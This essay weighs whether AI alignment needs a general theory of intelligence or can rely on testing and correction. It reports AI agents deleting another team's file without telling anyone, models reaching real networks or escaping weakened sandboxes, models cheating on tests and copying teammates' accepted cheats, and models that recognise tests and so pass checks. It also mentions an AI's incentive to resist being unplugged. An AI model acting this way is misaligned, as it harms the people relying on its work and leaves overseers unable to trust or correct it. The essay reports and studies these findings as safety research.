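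His analogy is a country that is thinking of making Bob its dictator. The citizens could test him first by making him mock dictator of his town and watching whether he abuses the position. But the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so abusing mock power is a very different choice from ordering the army to intimidate parliament. Bob's good conduct in the town is therefore weak evidence about what he would do with the army.

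A good theory of cognition might help. Researchers could use it to predict what state the AI's mind would enter if it really had such options, then create a similar state in the laboratory and observe what the AI did. But they would be relying on the theory to judge whether the two states were similar in the ways that matter, and they could not fully test the theory until they let the AI have the power.

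The obvious objection is that Bob goes from running a town to running a country in one step. Politicians usually move up through a series of offices, and if each one adds only a little power, their conduct in one office is fair evidence of how they will behave in the next. AI systems might likewise gain responsibility gradually, with people correcting faults along the way. Soares has written elsewhere that he expects early advanced systems to be able to overpower the rest of the world, and that many of his colleagues expect a smoother transition, which he has trouble picturing. A smooth transition would give people many more chances to test these systems, but at some point Bob would still become impossible to remove, and he might know when that was.

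A reader of the essay drew the opposite lesson from the Wright brothers, who solved control only once their gliders flew well enough for them to work on it. Perhaps alignment researchers also need more capable systems before they can make progress. The Wrights could learn this way partly because they practised over soft sand and usually survived their mistakes. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pilot whose flights inspired them, died after a crash in 1896, and others carried on with what he had learned. Soares worries about an AI accident that leaves nobody to carry on.

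He also uses the history of physics to show how a theory can pass every test so far and then fail under new conditions. Newtonian mechanics gives the kinetic energy of a satellite in low orbit correctly to about one part in two billion, but at 90% of the speed of light it gives less than a third of the true value. In the nineteenth century the warning signs were tiny. Mercury's orbit, for example, turned 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) more per century than the known planets could explain. Some astronomers looked for an unseen planet near the Sun, which was reasonable because an unexplained wobble in Uranus's orbit had led to the discovery of Neptune. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 by replacing Newton's theory of gravity.

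This example counts against relying on theory as well as on tests. If Newtonian mechanics could fail in an unfamiliar regime after two centuries of success, a new theory of intelligence could too. The history of nuclear weapons includes both successes and failures of theoretical prediction. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 worked even though nobody had tested its design at full scale. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

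So the argument supports the claim that a theory is necessary much better than the claim that it would be enough. Soares accepts this. He suggests giving the first powerful systems the smallest task that would suffice, just as Newtonian mechanics is good enough for launching satellites. His main recommendation is to stop building such systems, partly because he expects alignment research to speed up capability too.

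### Telling real solutions from false ones

Soares also doubts that officials could judge whether a system is safe. If governments halted AI progress and licensed only the teams that had solved alignment, one team might point out how rarely its AI uses bad language. Another might present evaluations showing that its AI cannot yet deceive people, and a third might have several AIs report one another. Soares thinks officials could not tell which of these claims, if any, to believe. Perhaps nobody understands these systems well enough to proceed, but no applicant would have a reason to say so, and officials would find it hard to keep refusing everyone without being able to say what was missing.

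He thinks officials could cope, with difficulty, if they had a mature science to consult, and he describes how researchers could show that they had one. They could write small programs by hand that do part of what a trained network does and that nobody previously knew how to write. They could predict a network's strange errors before anyone found them by trial and error. Several teams that had passed such tests could then offer competing theories of how the next, larger system would behave, and officials could follow the scientific consensus. These tests are useful because a fluent explanation alone would not pass them.

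Medicine is a partial counterexample. Doctors used aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and randomised trials can show that a drug is useless even if nobody understands the disease. Regulators can therefore reject false solutions without a mature theory if they have a good enough test. But a drug trial works because the patients in it resemble later patients, and because an illness does not become milder when a doctor is observing it. Soares's argument is strongest where AI tests have neither advantage. Where they have both, officials could treat safety claims much as they treat claims about drugs.

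### Does extrapolation need mathematics?

Even if people need some reason to think that test results will carry over to new situations, that reason might not be a theory. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued about this in online comments. Kosoy said that engineers get confidence from theory and tests together, and need more theory when the stakes are higher and the project is more unusual. People who send a spacecraft to Mars test its modules on Earth, but Kosoy wrote that "without theory you cannot extrapolate" from those tests to the mission.

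Shah replied that whatever allows people to extrapolate "need not be expressed in math with theorems". He regularly wrote code for new problems without a mathematical theory of how to write code, and the code usually worked. He objected only to the hope of theoretical guarantees of safety, not to theory in general. He argued that in a complicated environment, researchers either prove nothing or prove something from assumptions that turn out to be false.

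He gave the example of a designer who assumes that the forces on a bridge will never exceed some value and proves that the bridge will stand. It falls anyway, because the designer set that value without thinking of resonance, in which small pushes at the right rhythm add up. Kosoy answered that the theory would have revealed resonance to a designer who had never heard of it. In the simplest model, a rhythmic push of strength F makes a structure of mass m swing with amplitude

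F / (m × |ω₀² − ω²|)

where ω is the frequency of the push and ω₀ is the structure's natural frequency. As ω approaches ω₀ the swing grows without limit, however weak the push. Leonhard Euler had worked out the mathematics by 1739, yet in 1831 soldiers marching in step brought down a suspension bridge at Broughton, near Manchester. Kosoy is right that the equations contained the warning. Shah can reply that having the equations did not make people apply them.

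Kosoy also sketched what a guarantee for a neural network might look like. Suppose someone proved that a certain kind of network can learn any function in some class to a given accuracy. If the function that gives a human's decisions after a day's thought is in that class, and acting on those decisions is safe, then a network that learns to imitate them is also safe, within that accuracy. Shah expected that at least one of the assumptions needed to connect such a theorem to a real system would be implausible. He said he would change his mind significantly if he saw a mathematical definition of safety that seemed to him to capture the idea.

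A reader asked Paul Christiano whether he could imagine a safe system without an underlying mathematical theory. Part of his answer was that people might have no reason to expect trouble from a system that was intelligent only to the extent that it copied an intelligent person. He added that nobody yet knew how to build such a system that could compete with other AI. The reader objected that it would be only as intelligent as a human, and that the learning process might subtly distort the person's values.

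Shah defended imperfect methods with a game. Someone will flip a fair coin 21 times, and you have to say whether there were more heads or more tails. Machine A is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreporting each flip. Machine B never makes a mistake, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. Machine A gives the right answer about 97% of the time. If you try to build machine B, you are right 75% of the time, because you have to guess if it isn't ready.

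Shah meant this only to illustrate why an easier, less robust method can be the better bet. But the numbers hold only because a few misreported flips rarely change the majority. If a single mistake were fatal, machine A would get through 21 flips 81% of the time but 100 flips only 37% of the time, worse than the 50% chance of having machine B. The better plan depends on how many chances to fail there are and whether people can recover from a failure, so much of the disagreement is about premise 1.

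Kosoy and Shah disagree less than the quotations suggest. Kosoy agreed that under time pressure people might have to combine unrealistic mathematical models with data and informal reasoning, and Shah agreed that theory often helps. Their arguments make a good case for a weaker version of premise 2, that people need some reason to expect good behaviour to continue in new situations. The stronger version, that this reason must be a mathematical theory of intelligence, needs further argument.

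### Rockets and radio signals

*The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, offers an analogy. It is set in a world where people have aircraft and are thinking about rockets but have not worked out how objects move in space. Alfonso asks why Beth's institute does not simply design a rocket that can reach the Moon. Beth replies that a rocket aimed straight at the Moon would miss, and that nobody knows which direction would be better.

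In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Beth's institute is studying a cannonball fired from a high mountain on a perfectly round Earth with no air. At about 7.9 kilometres a second, the ball falls 4.9 metres in the first second while the ground curves away by the same amount, so it keeps circling the Earth. Alfonso objects that real rockets are not cannonballs. Beth replies that people who cannot work out the cannonball's path even in this simple case are too confused to plan a trip to the Moon. Yudkowsky uses the dialogue to defend research on ideal agents, some of them with unlimited computing power, which critics dismiss as unrealistic for similar reasons.

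The main objection to the analogy is that it takes for granted that minds follow simple laws. Readers know that Beth is right because they know that Newton's simple laws govern both cannonballs and rockets, but nobody knows whether minds have laws of that kind. Real missions to the Moon also involved plenty of trial and error. The first six American Ranger probes failed, mostly because of faulty equipment, before Ranger 7 sent back close-up pictures in 1964. Engineers could correct a probe's course in flight, so they did not need perfect aim at launch. But they used Newtonian mechanics to calculate the corrections, which weakens the example as a case against theory.

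In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), independent alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a more specific reason for wanting exact definitions. In his example, engineers try to stop a secure device from leaking secrets through stray radio signals by making sure those signals have zero correlation with the signals inside. An attacker still recovers information by using more complicated statistics. Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device leaks X². The correlation is zero because positive and negative values cancel out, but the leak always reveals whether X is zero, which is 0.92 of the signal's 1.58 bits of information.

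If the engineers instead make the mutual information zero, the radio signal carries no information about what is inside, so even the cleverest eavesdropper can't learn anything from it. Correlation is a proxy that works until somebody tries hard to get around it, whereas zero mutual information is what the engineers actually wanted. Wentworth calls a definition that holds up against such attempts a "True Name". He fears that present alignment methods rely on proxies like human approval, which a powerful system could obtain without doing what people want. He hopes that agent foundations can find the True Names of concepts such as goals and agents.

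But nobody has shown that these concepts have True Names. Even the successful definition covers only the channel the engineers thought to include, and an attacker might learn the same secrets by measuring how much electricity the device uses. Developers could also keep using imperfect proxies and limit how hard a system pursues them, just as zero correlation is good enough against an attacker who doesn't try very hard. But people want advanced AI largely because it can pursue a result harder than they can.

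## How far can alignment get by testing and correction alone?

People who reject premise 2 can agree that every test is an imperfect proxy, but developers don't have to rely on any single one. They can test a system, correct it and test it again, and use what they learn on the next model. This has already made AI systems behave better, although nobody has a theory of intelligence. On this view, it makes little sense to wait for a theory that may never arrive.

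### The empirical cycle

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache, where programmers' tools keep files for reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

The developers found this failure in a safety test. They learn of others from users' complaints or records of past work. They then change the training, perhaps by adding cleanup tasks in which the agent loses reward for deleting other people's files. Next they test the agent on new cases, such as a shared database or an email archive, because an agent that had only learned to leave build caches alone would pass the original test. Finally they deploy the new version gradually. A few users try it with backups in place, and it gets wider access if it does well. If it fails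 in use, the developers repeat the process.

Repeated testing and correction can make an agent much more reliable and still leave every failure that tests miss. Suppose a new agent fails in 10% of its tasks, and no test can reveal one in a hundred of those failures. Each round removes half of the failures that tests can reveal. After ten rounds, the measured failure rate has dropped from 9.9% to about 0.01%. The true rate has dropped only to 0.11%, because the hidden failures, which affect 0.1% of tasks, all remain. Their share of all failures has risen from 1% to about 91%.

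The cycle therefore works only if failures appear early, while little depends on the system, and are mild enough at first that people can still correct them. Later failures also have to resemble earlier ones closely enough that correcting the earlier ones helps.

There is some evidence that most failures are mild. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved. Nobody has verified the reports, but an AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible. How bad a failure is depends partly on what people let the agent do. Deleting the wrong folder is a nuisance on a test machine but a disaster on a hospital's server. A mild failure gives useful warning of a severe one if both come from the same mistake.

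The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, makes the assumption of resemblance. Anthropic research from August 2026 supports it. Models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But a model that never cheats when little is at stake might still cheat when it has much more to gain, like the accounting system that was honest until it could move money.

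A failure can also appear early without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company didn't find the fourth case, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. So the first step of the cycle, finding the failure, took seven months in one serious case, and Anthropic released newer models in the meantime.

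### Why defenders expect it to work

The essay *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* argues that deep networks gain ability at a fairly predictable pace, so developers can pause training when a model understands a good deal about human values but is not yet dangerous, and use that understanding to align it. The essay acknowledges that understanding alone is not enough. A system asked to fix climate change might know that nobody wants it to eliminate humans, and eliminate them anyway if that knowledge doesn't shape its goals.

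The proposed remedy is to tie the system's goals to concepts it has already learned. Training on human ratings does this roughly. A limited number of ratings can improve a model's answers to questions that nobody rated, because the model already has most of the concepts the raters are using. This is a good reason to think alignment may need less theory than early researchers expected, since nobody has to define human flourishing mathematically. But the essay concedes that the system would be only loosely aligned, in conditions like those of training. It leaves open whether the alignment would survive further learning or new circumstances, the cases in which a theory is needed according to premise 2.

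Anthropic's August 2026 risk report combines four arguments that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. Anthropic judges that two of them make it "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely", but that together they make it "very unlikely". This is reasonable if the arguments would fail for different reasons. Suppose a misaligned model has a 30% chance of passing each of two checks. It has a 9% chance of passing both if the results are independent, but a 30% chance if whatever lets it pass one check also lets it pass the other. A model that can recognise tests could pass several checks this way.

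Defenders can also point to evidence that training affects whether models cheat. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating in tests of hacking skills had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI concluded the behaviour depends heavily on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, as well as on its capability. This gives developers more to adjust than they would have if cheating came automatically with capability.

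### What falling numbers can show

Anthropic's Mythos models seem to have gone through this cycle of testing and correction recently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's July 2026 test. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

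*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests that Anthropic published in November. Testers put each model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). The newer Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

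A twelvefold drop on the same kind of test is good evidence that the newer model behaves differently in that test, but the cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. The 3.1% figure also isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, where a sandbox may be stronger and the incentives to misbehave different. Newer models don't always behave better, either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this OpenAI model made such attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

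The range is even wider between companies. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary they should respect or, as in the build cache case, meeting the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal reports that Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with some that InternetUA reports.

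| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The range is encouraging in one way, because it shows that a very capable AI model can still rarely cheat on tasks like these. Even one developer's models differ by a factor of almost eight. But each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. A score of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats about once in 125 runs of every scenario, or that it cheats in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. The second model would be much more dangerous to anyone whose work resembled that scenario. Results also vary between tests. Fable 5.2 cheated far more often on the single task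 that peralice tried, when the prompt didn't mention a benchmark.

AISI's own figures for OpenAI's models are less encouraging. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, over 475 runs each. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, so the three successive models showed no clear improvement. Asking the models about their behaviour did not reliably reveal the cheating. AISI reports that they described it as wrong less than half the time.

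### Agents that copy each other's cheating

A developer can accurately measure how an agent behaves alone and still be badly wrong about how it behaves in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, as if a test of addition expected 2 + 2 to make 5. An honest agent could submit correct code, which failed that test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected, which its instructions forbade.

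Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid put them in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Every agent could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. In the first round, when there was nothing to read, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

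Further experiments changed one detail at a time:

- When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share who copied the cheat dropped from 96% to 68%.
- An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.
- On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. The difference almost vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.
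- In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to start the spread. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, nobody cheated.

A developer who had tested only single agents would have expected a cheating rate of 7%. If half the agents in use came across an accepted cheat, the true rate would be about 50%. A larger team is also more likely to include an agent that cheats first. If 256 agents each independently cheat 0.8% of the time, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.992^256, or 87%. Whether the rest follow depends on the model. Several other OpenAI models and two small open models also copied accepted cheats, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases. Vaid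 mentions another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

The experiments show that an agent's not cheating when it works alone is poor evidence that it won't cheat when it works with other agents. They don't show how often cheating spreads among agents in ordinary use, because most of them used a single model and a cheat that Vaid had planted, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test.

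### Would a theory have predicted this?

Vaid did start from a theory about people. Social psychologists have found that people break a rule more readily after they see others break it with approval. Language models learn from human writing and human ratings, so Vaid expected accepted cheating to spread among them too, and it did. But the theory made no numerical predictions, and approval can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied a cheat even though the record showed that a reviewer had rejected it. Vaid suggests that the record also showed them how to cheat, since it contained working code that passed a test no honest solution could pass.

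A general theory of agents can offer an explanation of its own. Suppose an agent values acceptance at 1 and getting caught at −3, and thinks that a cheat has a probability p of acceptance. Cheating has positive expected utility if

p − 3(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.75

An agent that puts p at 0.6 stays honest, but if it sees a teammate's cheat accepted, it may raise its estimate to 0.9 and cheat. This explains the direction of the effect only if the agent cares more about acceptance than about the rule, and Claude Opus 5.5 apparently doesn't. Because models differ on this point, nobody could have used a theory of what all capable agents have in common to predict which models would copy a cheat. That would take a theory of what goals a particular kind of training produces.

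Defenders of testing can fairly reply that the study is an example of testing and correction. Vaid found a failure, worked out some of its causes and tried some remedies, without a theory of intelligence. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after they saw an unlabelled cheat, but only 12 did so when an honest teammate had posted a warning, and 2 after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat was labelled as accepted in the record. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only if it also passes hidden tests. But Vaid says companies had rapidly adopted teams of agents in the months before the study, so the correction came after deployment, which is tolerable when the harm is some bad code.

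### How much assurance is enough?

A mathematical proof would give the most assurance, though only in situations that satisfy its assumptions. Engineers usually rely on weaker evidence. Aviation regulators want each kind of catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can establish that by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers test the parts and calculate how often the whole will fail. If two systems each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours.

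That calculation needs a good understanding of how the parts fail, but not a theory of everything that flies. AI developers might hope to do something similar by having one model check another's work, but it is difficult to make the checks independent. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they probably share many weaknesses, and Vaid's agents influenced one another even when nobody told them to.

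People trust one another without demanding a proof or a one-in-a-billion failure rate, for example when they hire an accountant. Minai argues that AI with general intelligence should be held to the same standard. He uses "bounded alignment" to mean that an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, though not necessarily the best possible. He says people should expect no more of such an agent than of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

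Minai's reason is that useful agents need abilities that also make them risky. A robot that looks after people in a nursing home must handle situations nobody foresaw, so it needs to set its own subgoals, imagine what might happen and change its plans. The same abilities would allow it to deceive or disobey. He concludes that perfect alignment is impossible even in principle. That conclusion goes too far if it rests on ability alone, since most accountants are able to steal and never do. A better argument, which he also makes, is that such agents would keep learning, so their initial values could change.

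Minai doesn't think testing is sufficient even for a lower standard of alignment. He expects tests before deployment to guarantee little about agents that keep adapting afterward. He would rather build agents enough like animals for people to understand their motives, and teach them values in stages as their abilities grow, as parents do with children. He says that even bounded alignment will require a deeper understanding of general intelligence. So someone can give up on guarantees and still accept something close to premise 2, although the understanding Minai has in mind comes more from biology than from mathematics.

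Trust between people also depends on conditions that AI may not meet. People know roughly what other people want, because they share a biology and a way of life. They also make their mistakes separately. A dishonest accountant can rob a few clients before being caught, but if the copies of an AI model share a serious flaw, it could show up everywhere at once. Minai himself warns that humans may be no more able to constrain a much more intelligent AI than chimpanzees are to constrain humans.

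## Is intelligence the kind of thing that can have a general theory?

Nobody can test an AI system much more intelligent than people until somebody builds one. To understand such a system beforehand, people have to rely on features it will share with systems they can already study or with agents they can describe mathematically. Premise 3 is that such features exist and include the ones that matter for directing a system. Whether that is plausible depends on what kind of thing intelligence is.

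### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, compared intelligence with two properties from other sciences. One was momentum, which at everyday speeds is mass times velocity. If a 2-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres a second hits a 1-kilogram ball at rest and sticks to it, the pair moves at 2 metres a second, because total momentum stays the same. The same calculation works for railway wagons and asteroids.

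The other was biological fitness, roughly how well an organism does at leaving descendants. Biology makes little sense without it. But nobody has a simple formula for calculating an organism's fitness from its traits, and Ngo thought nobody ever would, because fitness depends on the whole organism and everything around it. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, but two copies cause a severe disease, so the gene can help a family where malaria is common and only harm it where there is no malaria.

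Ngo used the phrase "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence resembles momentum, which has a simple formula. People who hold this view tend to expect a simple, powerful theory of intelligence and an ideal way of making decisions, and to see contradictory preferences as a serious flaw even when they do no visible harm. Ngo didn't claim that all these ideas were false, but he was sceptical because intelligence in humans, animals and neural networks looks messy. People can cope with problems that evolution never prepared them for, such as algebra, which might suggest a general principle. Ngo replied that animals can also thrive in new environments, and nobody concludes that fitness has a simple formula.

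Vanessa Kosoy objected that fitness has a perfectly good definition, the expected number of descendants, and that biologists routinely build mathematical models on it. The sickle-cell gene shows how such a model works. Compared with people who have one copy, suppose people with no copies lose a fraction s of their fitness to malaria, and people with two copies lose a fraction t to the disease. Let q be the gene's share of the population's copies. A normal copy has a normal partner with probability 1 − q, and a sickle copy has a sickle partner with probability q, so the two versions do equally well when

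(1 − q) × s = q × t, which gives q = s/(s + t)

If s is 0.15 and t is 1, the gene's share settles at 13%. In parts of Africa the real figure is between 10% and 20%. If malaria disappears, s falls to zero and the gene gradually dies out.

This law is exact, and it covers any gene with the same pattern in any species. But it doesn't give the values of s and t, which somebody has to measure. Ngo replied to Kosoy that he had meant an account of how fitness arises from simpler traits. People could likewise define intelligence as average performance on a wide range of tasks without knowing how it works.

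So even if intelligence is like fitness, it could have exact general laws whose inputs people must measure case by case. That would confirm part of premise 3, but alignment researchers might need the inputs most. For example, a law that connects a system's goals to its behaviour is of limited use if they cannot find out what its goals are.

### Does perfect rationality make sense?

Ngo later decided that he had confused understanding how something functions with understanding its nature. People can do the first without the second. Georg Ohm published his law relating voltage, current and resistance in 1827, and engineers had built telegraphs and power stations by the time J. J. Thomson discovered the electron 70 years later. Knowing about electrons then helped physicists explain devices that don't obey Ohm's law, such as the vacuum tube.

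Ngo had assumed that MIRI was studying how intelligence functions. After an exchange with Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, he concluded that it was first trying to understand the nature of intelligence. He thought this aim was reasonable but doubted the method, which was largely to study agents that reason perfectly. He compared this to a biologist before Darwin trying to discover evolution by thinking about perfect fitness, perhaps an organism that lives forever and has infinitely many young. Ngo doubted that perfect fitness even makes sense as an idea. Darwin learned more from particular finches and barnacles, although Ngo acknowledged that Thomas Malthus's abstract argument about population growth might be evidence in favor of abstract methods.

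He therefore separated the claim that intelligence works in a lawlike way from the claim that it has a well-defined limit, perfect rationality. Someone could accept the first and reject the second.

The usual model of the limit is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It would need infinite computing power. Demski replied that agent foundations had inherited perfect rationality from older decision theory and was trying to break it down and fit it into the physical world. One of MIRI's main results, logical induction, concerns reasoners that have limited time and improve as they think. Ngo countered that if the starting point is incoherent, a cut-down version may be no better.

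Idealisation alone is not a good reason to dismiss this work. Carnot's perfect heat engine cannot exist either, but it sets a limit on the efficiency of every real one. Probability theory began with idealised gamblers, and insurers now depend on it. But in both cases, people can measure how far reality falls short of the ideal. To use AIXI in the same way, researchers would need to know how far, and in which direction, a trained network differs from it.

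### How much can people build on a rough theory?

Demski suspected that intelligence is more like fitness than momentum, and thought that this hardly mattered. Biologists who noticed the similarities between animals but had no theory of evolution would surely want one. They have also built further theory on fitness. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives spreads if

r × b > c

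where r is how closely the animals are related, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and c is the number the helper gives up. Full siblings have r = ½, so the gene spreads if giving up one offspring lets a sibling raise three more, because ½ × 3 is more than 1.

Rohin Shah asked what people had made with such theories. Satellite navigation would drift by about 11 kilometres a day if engineers ignored relativity, but he struggled to name a comparable use for the mathematics of fitness. Daniel Filan, another participant, suggested crop breeding and the advice against overusing antibiotics. Shah answered that farmers bred crops long before Darwin. The antibiotics example is better, but it follows almost directly from the theory, since the bacteria that survive a drug are the ones that multiply.

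Shah's explanation was that people can build many layers of work only on a very precise theory. A programmer who writes x + y in Python doesn't have to think about the circuits that do the addition, because the answer is practically always right. A search engine rests on many such layers. Shah guessed that no theory of rationality would be precise enough, and Demski agreed that this was the real disagreement.

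Filan said people had founded successful companies on vague theories of management, and lasting governments on vague theories of liberty. Shah accepted the examples but said each was only one layer above its theory. Filan also noted that an upper layer can tolerate faults in the one below, as a computer keeps working when a few of its transistors fail. If three components each give the right answer 90% of the time and the machine goes with the majority, it is right 97.2% of the time. But this works only if the components fail independently, and a wrong assumption in a theory of intelligence could mislead all its users in the same direction.

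Demski offered another way to be confident without precision. Security engineers don't need an accurate model of every attacker, because they look for an argument that depends on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah replied that those assumptions would have to be about the system people build. If that system is a large neural network, a rough theory of ideal reasoners gives little reason to be sure of any assumption about it. Shah's position is stronger until somebody makes such an argument for a real network.

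### The coastline of Africa

Kosoy takes a stronger position than Demski. She argues from Occam's razor, the principle that simpler theories deserve more trust, that people should expect a simple theory of intelligence to exist. Scientists expect the basic laws of physics to be simple, but nobody expects a simple formula for the coastline of Africa. Kosoy explains that Africa is one arbitrary continent among all those on all planets, so any description of it must include a lot of information to single it out. A general theory of planets can omit that information, and fundamental physics can omit even more.

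In this comparison, a human mind is like Africa, with quirks that come from evolution and the limits of brain cells, while a theory of all possible minds would be like physics. Kosoy considers such a theory more fundamental than physics, because it would describe how to form correct beliefs about anything, including physics. She would include limits on computing power in the theory, as long as they don't depend on a particular kind of computer.

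Kosoy also argues that alignment needs this most general level. The sciences an aircraft designer needs depend on the danger, so the designer can ignore particle physics but has to know some chemistry if the fuel might explode. Kosoy thinks AI is dangerous for a very general reason, because a system that optimizes hard for an imperfect measure of what people want tends to produce results they don't want. If she is right, the details of present networks are not the root of the problem, though she agrees that engineers will need to understand those too.

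A reader objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices (tables of numbers) uses eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a less obvious method that uses seven. Both methods can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the schoolbook method takes 8^10 multiplications, about 1.07 billion, and Strassen's takes 7^10, about 282 million. Later methods need even fewer steps on enormous matrices but are far more complicated. Perhaps simple designs for intelligence are similarly slow, and every design that works well is complicated.

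Kosoy answered that mathematicians could still have a theory in that case. Either they will find a best method simple enough to understand, or they will prove that better methods keep getting more complicated without end. Both results would add to our knowledge of multiplication, but neither would help someone check whether one particular tangled program contains a dangerous bug. People who have just trained a large network are closer to that position.

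Ngo thought that Kosoy had mostly restated the disagreement. He counted computational learning theory, the mathematics of how much data a learner needs, as evidence for her side, but as far as he knew, it had not played an important part in the success of deep learning. He thought it might be like the mathematics of evolution, which is correct but doesn't help anyone design a better bird.

Kosoy's argument makes it plausible that there are simple rules for reasoning well, but capable systems may not use those rules internally. The rules of arithmetic are simple and universal, yet a child, a calculator and a language model can all add correctly in quite different ways. Occam's razor also doesn't guarantee that a simple theory will be detailed enough for a given purpose. For example, a sailor with a good theory of planets still needs a chart to avoid the rocks off Africa.

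### Three uses for a theory

By 2020 people had argued about this for years, often without agreeing on what they disagreed about. Issa Rice, writing as riceissa, sorted the arguments for agent foundations into three kinds, based on the very different things people want from a theory.

| Purpose of the theory | Must it be precise? | Must it cover all capable systems? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
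| Reduce confusion about how reasoning works | No | Roughly | Rough ideas may not reach the systems people build |
| Build an agent that its makers understand from the ground up | Yes | No | A precise theory may not exist |
| Predict what any given agent will do | Yes | Yes | Some agents may be impossible to analyse |

Several MIRI researchers described their aim as reducing confusion. One example is the insight that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, which makes the option of unplugging a dangerous AI less reassuring. Understanding this requires no equations. Shah agreed that this insight was important because it is directly about AI safety, but he doubted that MIRI's technical work was equally direct. Ngo was also enthusiastic about reducing confusion, but wanted researchers to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic.

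People who favoured a theory disagreed about whether predicting arbitrary agents was a realistic goal. Rob Bensinger of MIRI did not think anyone could have a theory that does this while advanced AI is still new, and Kosoy considers the goal too ambitious. John Wentworth said it was his main goal and that he expected the problem to be solvable. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, later added a more modest argument, that the research may have incidental uses. That may well be true, but it is also true of a lot of mathematics, so it doesn't show that this research deserves priority.

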